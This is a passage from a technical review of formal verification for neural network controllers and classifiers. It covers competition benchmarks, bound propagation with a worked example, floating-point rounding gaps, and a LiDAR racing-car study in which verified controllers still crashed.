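Wang and colleagues name three main obstacles to scaling: the number of state variables, the length of the control step and the number of steps. The number of state variables affects Taylor models directly because their polynomials use those variables. A general cubic polynomial has 35 coefficients in four variables and 455 in twelve.

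The tools performed very differently on the quadrotor problem, which has twelve dimensions. The quadrotor's three position and three velocity variables each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, while its angles and rotation rates start at zero. CORA proved the specification for this whole set of starting states at once. CROWN-Reach had to split the set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 pieces and took about a hundred times as long. JuliaReach could not prove the specification for the full set, although the controller appeared to work in simulations. It proved the specification in 10 seconds after its developers shrank each of the six ranges to between −0.004 and 0.004.

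That smaller box is 100 times narrower in six dimensions, so tiling the original set would take 100^6, or 10^12, boxes. Verifying them one after another at 10 seconds each would take about 300,000 years. The developers could probably use larger boxes, since they report only one reduced size. But the calculation shows how little of the full problem a proof on a reduced initial set can cover when many variables are uncertain.

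In their own comparison, Wang and colleagues used POLAR-Express to verify a closely related quadrotor problem in 529 seconds on a six-core computer. None of the six other tools finished, and CORA stopped after 20 control steps. The result depends on the tool's version, its settings and the details of the problem, so CORA's later success in the competition doesn't mean that twelve-dimensional problems are routine.

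Cart-pole has only four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a horizon of ten seconds contains 500 control steps. The unicycle has the same number of variables and the same horizon but only 50 steps, and three tools completed its proof in about ten seconds or less. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make cart-pole hard to verify, since each step can add over-approximation. The target may matter just as much, because the cart's position and the pole's angle start in ranges 0.2 wide and have to end in ranges 0.002 wide. Even a small over-approximation is then enough to make the proof fail.

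CORA verified cart-pole only after its developers shrank all four starting ranges to 40 per cent, which left about 2.6 per cent of the original volume. Verifying the whole original set looks feasible, because 81 boxes of the reduced size, three per dimension, would cover it and take about five hours at 227 seconds each. This estimate assumes that the outer boxes are no harder than the central one, but they may well be harder because the pole starts further from upright.

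No tool solved the docking problem, although its equations of motion are linear and its network, with 512 neurons, is about as large as the unicycle's. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition, which requires that the spacecraft's speed not exceed 0.2 plus 0.002054 times its distance from the docking partner. A more specific difficulty may be that the spacecraft can start very close to this limit. At the nearest starting position the distance is about 99, so the limit is 0.403. The fastest start there has a speed of 0.28 in each of two directions, or 0.396 overall. This is within 2 per cent of the limit, so a computed set that is even slightly too large will cross it.

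JuliaReach's results fit this explanation, because it proved the property once its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which reduces the fastest starting speed to 0.198. Wang and colleagues used an easier version of the problem, with a smaller network, one exact starting velocity and starting positions between 24 and 26 in each direction. In that version the speed starts at 0.195 and the limit is about 0.27. POLAR-Express, CORA and JuliaReach all proved it safe over 120 control steps, three times as many as in the competition. Tightness can't be the full explanation, though, because CORA's computed set for the competition version also grew out of control over time.

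GoTube, an earlier entrant, got further in the 2024 round by aiming for less than a proof. According to Manzanas Lopez's report, it handled the full cart-pole problem in 40 seconds and a docking problem with half the starting ranges in 54 seconds. Its results hold with 90 per cent confidence, which is far too weak for most safety claims about vehicles.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

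The robot navigation problem comes with two controllers that differ only in their training. They have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the same plant, initial set and specification. The standard controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the network using individual states. Training for the robust controller replaced each state with a set of nearby states and updated the network using the whole set.

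CORA verified the robust controller in 2.3 seconds and the standard one in 412 seconds. It failed to verify the standard controller in 2024, but now succeeds by repeatedly splitting the initial set. CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces and 22 seconds for the robust controller, and 640 pieces and 135 seconds for the standard one. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the robust controller.

A network trained on whole sets presumably gives similar commands in similar states, so the reachable set spreads less. Whatever the mechanism, the effect is large and appears in tools that work quite differently. This suggests that changing how a controller is trained can help verification more than improving the verifier.

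Still, this comparison covers one pair of networks on one small plant, so the standard controller may have done poorly by chance. Sasaki and colleagues also don't compare how well the two controllers drive. The approach requires the owner to be willing to retrain the network, though that is a smaller demand than the redesign Julian and Kochenderfer needed for HorizontalCAS.

Of the two double-pendulum controllers, labelled "less robust" and "more robust", the more robust one violates its specification. However, it has a stricter specification than the other controller, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

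### Small changes that break a transfer

The general tools were poorly suited to aircraft collision avoidance, where many of these methods started. VerticalCAS consists of nine networks, and the previous advisory determines which one runs next. Its plant is modeled in discrete one-second steps. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports this combination, so both teams wrote a custom algorithm. Their results on this problem therefore show that the methods transfer, but not that the tools do.

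The problem also had to become simpler. In the original version, the pilot can respond to many advisories with any of three accelerations, which allows up to 3^10, or 59,049, sequences over ten seconds. The organisers let the tools assume one of two fixed rules instead. The pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. The second rule isn't necessarily the worst case, because an acceleration that closes the gap now may trigger a different advisory a second later, and another choice might have led to a worse outcome.

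With the middle acceleration, the three tools that tried VerticalCAS found the specification satisfied for the two slower initial descents and violated for the two faster ones. The violations are weak evidence about the networks' quality. In the fastest case, the aircraft starts at most 133 feet above the intruder and descends at 28.5 feet per second. No advisory could have prevented this violation, because even if the pilot immediately began the strongest allowed climb, the benchmark's equations would put the aircraft 97.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds, inside the forbidden 100 feet. It also wouldn't be a near mid-air collision, since the aircraft would still be 23 seconds from meeting horizontally.

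The single pendulum shows that a verdict can depend on how often the controller updates its command. In the competition's version, the network reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the pendulum's angle stays in the required range from half a second onward. immrax can only handle a network that responds continuously, so its developers analysed that system instead and found a simulated run that had not reached the required range after half a second. The two verdicts can both be correct, but the proof for the sampled controller does not carry over to the continuous one, even though the plant, the network and the initial set are identical.

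immrax's result on attitude control is unusable as it stands. The results table in the 2026 report lists the specification as falsified, while the text says that the developers verified it. The report's discussion names attitude control as a problem where continuous feedback changes the outcome, and Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had noted the same disparity a year earlier, which favours the table. But the problem statement is itself confusing. It requires the system to avoid an unsafe region and then adds that the aim is to show that this specification does not hold. A tool that proved the region unreachable could therefore end up with either label.

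### Plant and network in one graph

Most of these tools use one kind of mathematics for the network and another for the plant. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both, so it can't take full advantage of the methods specialists have developed for large networks. CLIPPER, the algorithm Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, instead puts the plant into a form that a network verifier can process.

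CLIPPER first bounds each nonlinear term in the equations of motion, such as a car's speed multiplied by the cosine of its heading. It computes bounds on a grid, then fits one flat surface below the term and another above it. Network verifiers bound individual neurons in the same way, with a linear function on either side. CLIPPER can therefore copy the network and the plant for every control step, join the copies into one graph and propagate bounds through it, which preserves how later states depend on earlier ones. Because this takes a lot of computation, CLIPPER first tries a faster analysis that keeps only a box at each step, and uses the full graph where the faster bounds fail.

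If the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem. It can split a neuron into its on and off cases, or cut the range of a state variable at any time step. On two problems, each split into 96 pieces, cutting at intermediate steps produced final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting only the initial set, but took somewhat more time.

Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 instances, more than any other tool in their comparison. In six of the ten, it proved that the specification holds. In the other four, the specification doesn't hold, and the instance counts as solved because CLIPPER computed a reachable set. The twelve instances come from nine of the competition's problems, leaving out cart-pole, the double pendulum and VerticalCAS. No tool in the comparison solved the quadrotor or docking problems.

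The comparison also takes place in discrete time, where the plant's new state at each step is its old state plus the current rate of change multiplied by the length of the step. On the competition's original versions of these twelve instances, CORA and CROWN-Reach each settled eleven. In discrete time, CORA solved eight and CROWN-Reach four. CROWN-Reach has no discrete mode, so Akinwande and colleagues changed its source code and switched off the part that searches for violations. They used its published settings, but the drop from eleven to four is still partly due to running the tool on a kind of problem it wasn't built for. CLIPPER's lead is therefore evidence about discrete-time problems only, since it wasn't tested on the original versions.

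The jumps also change whether some specifications hold. All four competition tools proved that the TORA cart reaches its target under two of its controllers, but in discrete time both specifications fail. In continuous time, TORA's motion is close to an oscillation of constant size. When the plant jumps half a second at a time, each step enlarges the oscillation by a factor of √(1 + 0.5²), or about 1.12. After ten steps the oscillation has tripled, and the cart misses the target.

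The same arithmetic casts doubt on one of CLIPPER's six proofs, that a third TORA controller keeps the cart within 2 units of the centre. The paper lists a step of one second for this controller. Under the listed equations, a cart that starts in the middle of the initial set, at position 0.65 with velocity −0.65, is at 0 after one step, at about −1.3 after two and at about −2.6 after three, which is outside the safe region. Either the tools ran with a shorter step than the paper lists, or the proof is wrong.

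CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of these problems, which may be its most useful result for the question of scaling. On the unicycle, only 7 of the network's 500 neurons could switch between on and off within the sets it examined. Most of the looseness came from the plant. For controllers this small, nonlinear equations of motion are a greater obstacle than the network, and a better network verifier would help little on its own.

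Another weakness is that CLIPPER reports its sets as upright boxes. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide as the square. If that box is then turned and boxed again, and so on for eight turns in total, the final box is 16 times as wide as the original square, even though eight turns bring the square back to where it started. Akinwande and colleagues suspect that this explains why CORA, whose sets can rotate, was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, where the vehicle's heading changes. CLIPPER took 79 seconds on the unicycle, compared with 13 for CORA, and 865 seconds on the standard navigation controller, compared with 265.

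To test CLIPPER on a larger network, Akinwande and colleagues applied it to a simulated car that uses camera images to brake for an obstacle. The plant has only two variables and linear equations. Cai, Fan and Bak had earlier divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these, but 1,105 needed no analysis of the network because drag alone would stop the car in time, even if the controller never braked. CLIPPER's analysis of the network and plant together settled the other 11. The experiments took 120 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and 2,752 cells remain undecided.

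## How large a network can be checked on its own

None of the controllers in the twelve competition problems had more than a thousand neurons. Verifiers can handle much larger networks if they leave out the plant and prove something only about the network's outputs. In 2026, one verifier proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. This progress is of limited use for cars and robots, though, because verifiers can prove only very narrow properties of large networks.

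### Two neurons by hand

The strongest verifiers combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and a network with two neurons is enough to show how both work. Suppose a small network decides how hard a car should brake. Its inputs are the closing speed x₁ and the gap x₂, both scaled to run from −1 to 1. It has two ReLU neurons, A and B, and its output y is the braking command:

A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2.5)

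B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = A − B

The specification is that the car always brakes at least a little, so y must stay above zero.

The verifier first bounds the input to each neuron. Over all allowed values of x₁ and x₂, the input to A, x₁ − x₂ + 2.5, lies between 0.5 and 4.5. Because it is never negative, A always passes it on and is called a stable neuron. The input to B lies between −2 and 2, so B may be on or off and is called unstable.

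Plain interval arithmetic would now combine the smallest A, 0.5, with the largest B, 2, which gives only a lower bound of −1.5 for y. These two values can't occur together, because both require a large gap, but A is smallest when the closing speed is low and B is largest when it is high.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of this by replacing each unstable ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below. If the neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l). It is also at least αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. The verifier starts at the output and works backwards, and for each neuron it picks the line that gives a valid lower bound on y. The network subtracts B, so the verifier needs the upper line, which is (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1. This gives

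y ≥ (x₁ − x₂ + 2.5) − (0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1) = 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 1.5.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, where it equals −0.5. That is better than −1.5 but still doesn't prove the specification.

Branch and bound now splits the unstable neuron, B, into two cases. If B is off, y equals x₁ − x₂ + 2.5, which is at least 0.5. If B is on, y equals 2.5 − 2x₂, which is also at least 0.5. The command is positive in both cases, so the proof is complete.

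The verifier could also have split the inputs. Li and colleagues describe a rule that cuts the input with the largest product of its slope in the lower bound and the width of its range. Here that input is the gap, x₂. Cutting its range in half proves the lower half but leaves a bound of −0.17 for the upper half. Cutting the upper half again gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1, which completes the proof with three boxes. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five, and a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. A camera image with thousands of pixels has too many ranges to cut, so splitting neurons is usually better.

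α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, is named after two refinements of this procedure. The first adjusts the slope α of each lower line to tighten the bounds. The second uses β to include the condition behind a split, such as "x₁ + x₂ is at least 0", in the next round of bounds. nnenum, the tool that Puthumanaillam and colleagues combined with Verse, also splits ReLUs, but it works forwards from the inputs and runs on ordinary processors. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, treats the on-off choices as a logic problem and uses a solver to search for a combination that violates the specification.

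### Why the parameter count is a poor guide

According to Li and colleagues, computing the bounds once takes about as long as one backward pass in training, so the time grows with the number of parameters. But how many times the verifier has to compute them depends on how many neurons are unstable, since each unstable neuron can double the number of cases. A large network with few unstable neurons can therefore be easier to verify than a small one with many.

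The number of unstable neurons depends heavily on the width of the input set. If both inputs in the braking example run only from −0.5 to 0.5, B is still unstable, but its upper line fits more closely and the first bound on y is 1, so the verifier doesn't need to split any neurons. If sensors have narrowed both inputs to between 0.2 and 0.4, B is always on and the bound is exact. This also helps explain why CLIPPER never had to split a neuron in the control problems.

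One can also make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. In the example, the stable neuron A could be replaced by

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + 2.5,

which has the same value for every allowed input but contains two unstable neurons. Splitting B is then no longer enough for a proof, because the bound in the "on" case is −0.5. Two researchers at George Mason University used the same idea in ReluSplitter, a tool that turns stable neurons into unstable ones while preserving the network's behaviour. They applied it to ACAS Xu networks and some image classifiers to produce harder test problems.

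Those problems were part of the annual competition for network verifiers, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The two best tools solved all 120 problems in the ReluSplitter set. PyRAT, a French tool that had solved every ordinary ACAS Xu problem, solved 78 per cent of them.

The clearest evidence in the competition comes from one network, the 138-million-parameter image classifier VGG-16. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of its 18 properties in 9 to 26 seconds each, but needed 1,051 to 1,103 seconds for each of the other three. Network size can't explain the difference, because the network was the same every time. The input sets ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and the slow cases were presumably among the wider ones.

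Size still matters for many tools, because a large network takes a lot of memory and every pass through it is slow. Only four of the thirteen entrants proved anything about VGG-16. nnenum, which its team had entered for this benchmark, solved none of the 18 problems.

### From ACAS Xu to VGG-16

In VNN-COMP, each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or for a valid counterexample, which is an input for which the network breaks the specification. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer. All the problems are open-loop, although some networks have equations of motion built in.

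The ACAS Xu benchmark applies ten properties to the 45 networks. Four properties cover all 45 networks and the other six cover one each, which makes 186 problems. When researchers first posed them, some took days and others never finished. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a newcomer, Vibecheck, each solved all 186. PyRAT completed each of the first 45 proofs in less than three seconds. nnenum solved 183 and lost points on one of the remaining three. This popular benchmark no longer distinguishes between the best tools on open-loop properties like these.

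The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, which won the competition. Only one tool did better on any of these benchmarks, and that result, on the vision transformers, is doubtful.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Indoor robot images | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 99% |
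| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Object detection | Unclear | 72 | 66 | 0 | 92% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |

The vision transformers have about 1,800 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems unsolved. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound these products as well as the individual neurons. By contrast, five verifiers solved all 32 problems on a set of networks with up to 67 million parameters, but those networks have only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero.

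The shares in the table are not success rates for typical images. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, removed problems that a simple bounding method could verify and those for which an attack program found a counterexample. It also removed the easiest CIFAR-100 problems. The object detector's parameter count is uncertain. Ladner and colleagues list the detector's input as 1 to 308 numbers, which can't be right for a network that takes a 52-by-52-pixel colour image, so their parameter count may be wrong too.

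ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems in about one second each. This could be a breakthrough, but the benchmark's proposers warn that their filtering removed most of the problems that could expose a false proof. On another benchmark, where eight specifications were false, ACT found a valid counterexample for one and lost points on the other seven. It may have lost those points for false proofs or for counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. ACT also didn't enter SoundnessBench, a set of problems whose designers hid counterexamples where standard attacks would miss them. Even α,β-CROWN lost points on one SoundnessBench problem, and NeuralSAT, a tool that runs without tuning for each benchmark, lost points on eight.

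Vibecheck came second overall and received no penalties. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. Bak had previously analysed ACAS Xu with Tran.

The competition is good evidence that tools for open-loop verification transfer between applications. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, on networks for aircraft, power grids, malware detection and many other uses. It had also won the year before, against a smaller field, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Teams choose their tools' settings, and the organisers want less tuning in future rounds, but the same program clearly works on networks with very different purposes.

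### How little each proof covers

A proof about an image classifier usually shows only that the network's answer for one photograph stays the same if the pixels change by at most a certain amount. The 18 proofs for VGG-16 therefore cover small changes to a few images, and in the narrowest case only one pixel may change.

The vision transformers have two or three layers and classify tiny images correctly about 60 per cent of the time. The properties checked for them allow each colour value to change by one step on a scale of 255, a difference most people couldn't see. The object detector is a version of YOLOv2 with its main part replaced by a much smaller network. Its specification requires at least one predicted box to still identify the same object with enough confidence after the image changes. This is closer to what a car needs than a classifier's label, but it doesn't require the network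 to find every pedestrian.

The indoor robot benchmark, MetaRoom, uses camera movements instead of arbitrary pixel changes, which is a more natural specification for a robot. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are tiny, for example 0.00001 metres forwards or backwards, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. That turn shifts the view of an object ten metres away by about 0.04 millimetres. If each proof covers 0.00001 metres in either direction, it would take 50,000 proofs to cover one metre of travel along a single line, and the robot may also turn, move sideways or meet different lighting.

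The traffic sign networks did worst. They are binary networks, which restrict most weights to +1 or −1 so that they can run on cheap, low-power hardware. The specifications allow each pixel value to change by 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems, and no tool proved any of them. The 80 per cent counted as solved are therefore all cases in which a small change to the image made the network misread the sign. Judging by the order of the results, most of the nine undecided problems allow a change of only one unit.

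Training can make proofs easier, as it did for the robot navigation controllers. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make them verifiable and posed 10,000 problems on each. α,β-CROWN still reached the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem on 2,994 of the 60,000. Those attempts took about 35 days of computing in total.

With changes of up to 2 steps out of 255, the verifier timed out on 6.6 per cent of the problems for one network and 14.3 per cent for a wider version of it. For a second pair, tested with changes of up to 8 steps, it timed out on only 1.3 per cent for each network. Larger changes normally make verification harder, but Kaulen had trained the second pair specifically for them, which probably made the networks' outputs less sensitive. This training also lowered their accuracy to about 57 per cent, compared with 84 to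 85 per cent for the first pair. A carmaker would probably find that loss of accuracy unacceptable in a network that recognises pedestrians.

Models that control robots from camera images can be far larger than anything in the competition. OpenVLA, an openly available model from 2024 that controls a robot arm from images and written instructions, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as VGG-16. The parameter count alone wouldn't rule out a proof about a few pixels. The architecture is a greater obstacle, because OpenVLA is a transformer with dozens of layers, and transformers with only two or three are still hard to verify. A useful specification would also have to cover far more than one slightly altered image.

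### When the hardware rounds

A proof about a network can be correct and still not hold for the program that runs in a car. Most verifiers analyse an ideal network that computes with real numbers, whereas a processor rounds each number to a limited number of digits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this rounding makes the deployed network a different mathematical object from the one that verifiers analyse.

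The expression 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 1, but a processor working from left to right in single precision, a common format for neural networks, returns 0. Single precision has room for only 24 binary digits, so the processor rounds 2^24 + 1 down to 2^24 before subtracting. The answer is 1 in double precision, which keeps more digits, and also in single precision if the processor subtracts before adding. A network adds up thousands of products, and hardware that works on many of them in parallel may add them in a different order from one run to the next.

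Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't solve this problem, because the result still concerns the ideal network. Interval arithmetic that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up gives a range that always contains the exact answer. But Szász and colleagues show that guaranteeing the range also contains the deployed network's answer requires knowing the order in which the hardware adds. They also show that someone could deliberately build a network that passes verification but behaves differently once deployed, and that every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

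Accidental failures are most likely where the proof has little margin. In the braking example, y is always at least 0.5, so rounding errors of around a ten-millionth can't make it negative. Rounding is more likely to violate a specification that compares two nearly equal outputs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), which checks the network's program code, gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign never decreases as its input grows in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. A car's controller could therefore brake less as the gap shrinks, even though a proof in exact arithmetic rules this out.

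A guarantee proved for the ideal network transfers to the deployed one only if the proof's margin exceeds the largest change that rounding can make to the output. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point, as a promising alternative because engineers can bound its rounding errors. Bak and Tran run the network on every grid point, which could also avoid the gap between the ideal and deployed networks if the analysis uses the same hardware and software as the aircraft and the results don't vary between runs.

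Rounding also complicates the judging of VNN-COMP. Earlier rounds accepted a counterexample if it broke the specification to within a small tolerance. This effectively changed the problem, so one tool could prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required every counterexample's input to satisfy the stated limits exactly, and they ran the network on that input with a fixed version of the same software. If the output broke the specification exactly, the counterexample overruled any claimed proof. If it did so only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still got full points, but the counterexample didn't count against a tool that reported a proof.

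Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the new rule is a compromise, because the reference software rounds too. The rule still allows contradictory answers to earn points. On a new benchmark of 50 cruise-control problems, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 and found 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17. So on at least one problem, α,β-CROWN reported a proof where the other two reported a violation. None of the three lost points, presumably because the violation fell within the tolerance.

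## A racing car verified in a model and driven on a track

A closed-loop proof relies on models of the vehicle and its sensors, and these can be wrong by much more than the slight change that rounding makes to a network's output. The direct test of how much this matters is to run a verified controller on a real machine and count the failures. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, did this with the F1/10, a racing car about half a metre long that steers by LiDAR, a sensor that measures the distance to the first obstacle along each laser ray it sends out. The ten networks that had passed verification hit a wall in 10 of 100 runs in a hallway prepared to suit the sensor, and in 36 of 100 runs in the same hallway left as it was.

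### The hallway and the laser

The car must drive down a hallway, make a 90-degree right turn and get about halfway along the next hallway. It starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre range across the middle of the first hallway, and the proof covers seven seconds, or 70 control steps. The specification requires the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls. The throttle is constant, so the network sets only the steering angle, and the car's top speed is about 2.4 metres per second.

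The plant model has only four state variables (two for position, one for speed and one for heading), but the network's input makes the proof difficult. Unlike the controllers in the competition problems, which receive the state directly, this one receives only LiDAR distances, so the proof also needs a model that computes those distances from the car's position and heading.

For a straight wall, the length of a ray is the car's perpendicular distance from the wall divided by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the perpendicular. Near the turn, a ray can hit any of four walls, so the formula has four cases.

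Dividing by a cosine makes some rays very sensitive to the car's heading. If the wall is 0.75 metres away, a ray that hits it head-on changes in length by about a tenth of a millimetre when the car turns by one degree. The same turn can lengthen a ray at 80 degrees to the perpendicular from 4.32 to 4.79 metres. Near a corner, if the car's position is uncertain enough that a ray could hit either of two walls, the verifier has to follow both possibilities, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

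Ivanov and colleagues could not express this model in any of the other closed-loop tools available at the time. They used their own tool, Verisig.

### Turning a network into a hybrid system

Flow*, the plant analyser that several later tools also build on, handles systems that mix continuous motion with discrete jumps, but it cannot handle neural networks directly. Verisig therefore rewrites the network as such a system. It does this for networks that use smooth S-shaped activation functions instead of ReLUs, either the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), or the similar tanh.

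The sigmoid's slope can be computed from its value, as σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) uses this to introduce a variable g that starts at 0.5 and changes at the rate x·g·(1 − g). After one unit of time, g equals σ(x). For a neuron with input 2, g rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If the input can be anything from 1 to 2, the reachable set of g after one time unit is the range from 0.73 to 0.88, exactly the range of the neuron's possible outputs.

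The whole loop then works as follows.

1. The LiDAR model turns the car's possible positions and headings into distances, and the first layer's weights turn these into inputs for its neurons.
2. Each neuron's g runs for one unit of artificial time, while the physical clock stands still.
3. The system jumps. It combines the results using the next layer's weights, resets every g and runs again, until the last layer gives a steering angle.
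4. The car moves for a tenth of a second at that angle, and the process starts again.

The conversion is exact, so any looseness in the bounds comes from Flow*. It also keeps the network and the plant in a single system, which preserves the link between state and command. That link is especially important here because all the distances depend on three numbers, the car's two position coordinates and its heading. A tool that passed on a separate interval for each ray would allow combinations of distances that the car could never measure.

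Tracing a curve for every neuron takes a lot of computation. A later version of Verisig replaces each curve with a short polynomial and a bound on its error. In one example, where a neuron's input lies between 0.094 and 0.277, a quadratic differs from the curve by at most 0.000016. Using polynomials made verification roughly ten times as fast. On one of the racing-car networks, each part of the starting range took less than an hour to verify, whereas some had previously taken more than a day.

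Verisig also verified a quadrotor, a cruise controller and a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, which is good evidence that the tool transfers to other systems. But it was slow by current standards. Its faster version needed about 25 minutes for each of 20 parts of the cruise-control problem, while the tools in the 2026 competition solved a very similar problem in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

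### What Verisig could prove

Ivanov and colleagues trained 16 networks by reinforcement learning, each with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 tanh neurons. The reward penalized sharp steering, partly because smooth controllers are easier to verify. Twelve networks used 21 LiDAR rays, two used 41 and two used 61.

To limit over-approximation, the researchers cut the 20-centimetre starting range into slices 0.5 centimetres wide and verified each separately. If that failed, they tried slices of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres, and gave up after ten hours at the smallest size. Verisig verified ten of the twelve networks with 21 rays. Of the two with 41 rays, it verified the smaller on 98 of 100 slices, and the researchers ended the runs on the other two slices after 24 hours. It verified neither network with 61 rays. The car's LiDAR produces 1,081 rays, so the practical limit of 41 was about 4 per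 cent of a full scan.

Each of the ten verified networks took between 53 and 466 processor-hours, calculated by multiplying the average time per slice by the number of slices. The neural network accounted for only 8 to 20 per cent of that time. The car and the LiDAR model accounted for the rest, so a faster network verifier would have helped little. CLIPPER's later results on the unicycle suggested the same.

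The table shows the twelve networks with 21 rays, the ones the researchers then used to drive the real car. DDPG and TD3 are the two training algorithms; TD3 is newer and more stable.

| Training | Neurons per layer | Slice width | Hours per slice | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, unmodified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPG | 64 | 0.2 cm | 1.1 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG | 64 | 0.5 cm | 1.6 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
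| DDPG | 64 | Not verified | – | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 0.2 cm | 4.7 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 0.2 cm | 4.5 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | Not verified | – | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 1.3 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 2.2 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 2.4 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 0.5 cm | 6.4 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
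| TD3 | 128 | 0.5 cm | 5.9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 0.5 cm | 3.8 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

### Why verified controllers crashed

The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modelled one, but some of its surfaces were reflective. When a surface deflects a laser ray, the sensor receives nothing back and registers no obstacle. A wall one metre away can then appear to be at least five metres away, the maximum range in the model. Covering most of the reflective surfaces reduced these faults but did not eliminate them, and Ivanov and colleagues also attribute the remaining crashes to these faults.

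The LiDAR model was fairly good otherwise. With the car standing still, more than 90 per cent of the rays that came back were within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction. But the model has no error term, so strictly speaking the proof doesn't cover a reading that is off by even one centimetre. The proved property also failed more often than the car crashed, because the specification required a 0.3-metre gap, but the researchers counted a run as unsafe only if the car hit a wall.

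The researchers conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the environment resembles the model, but their data support only the weaker claim that verified controllers are mostly safe in such an environment. The two networks that Verisig could not verify were safe in 19 of 20 runs there, slightly better than the verified ones. In the unmodified hallway, one of the two did well and the other crashed every time. Two networks are too few for a firm conclusion, but this experiment gives little reason to think that passing verification made a controller safer on the real car.

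The training algorithm predicted safe runs better. In the unmodified hallway, the six TD3 networks were safe in 50 of 60 runs, and the four verified DDPG networks were safe in 14 of 40. The researchers also suggest that networks needing thinner slices are more sensitive to their inputs. The results fit this loosely, with exceptions in both directions.

Simulation predicted the crashes better once it included missing rays. The researchers simulated four of the verified networks with five rays randomly removed around the turn. The simulated car was safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of runs. On the real car in the unmodified hallway, the same networks were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of 10.

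A proof could in principle cover missing rays, but it would be hard because there are 20,349 ways to lose five rays out of 21, and the combination can change at every control step. The verifier could instead let every ray read anything from its true distance to the maximum, but that set of possible readings would probably be too large to prove anything. A proof would also require a controller that is safe under such faults, and the researchers could not train one. The guarantee therefore did not transfer from the model to the real car, mainly because of the sensor. The model of the car's motion, which is usually the focus of closed-loop verification, seems to have been adequate.

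### Any track built from five kinds of segment

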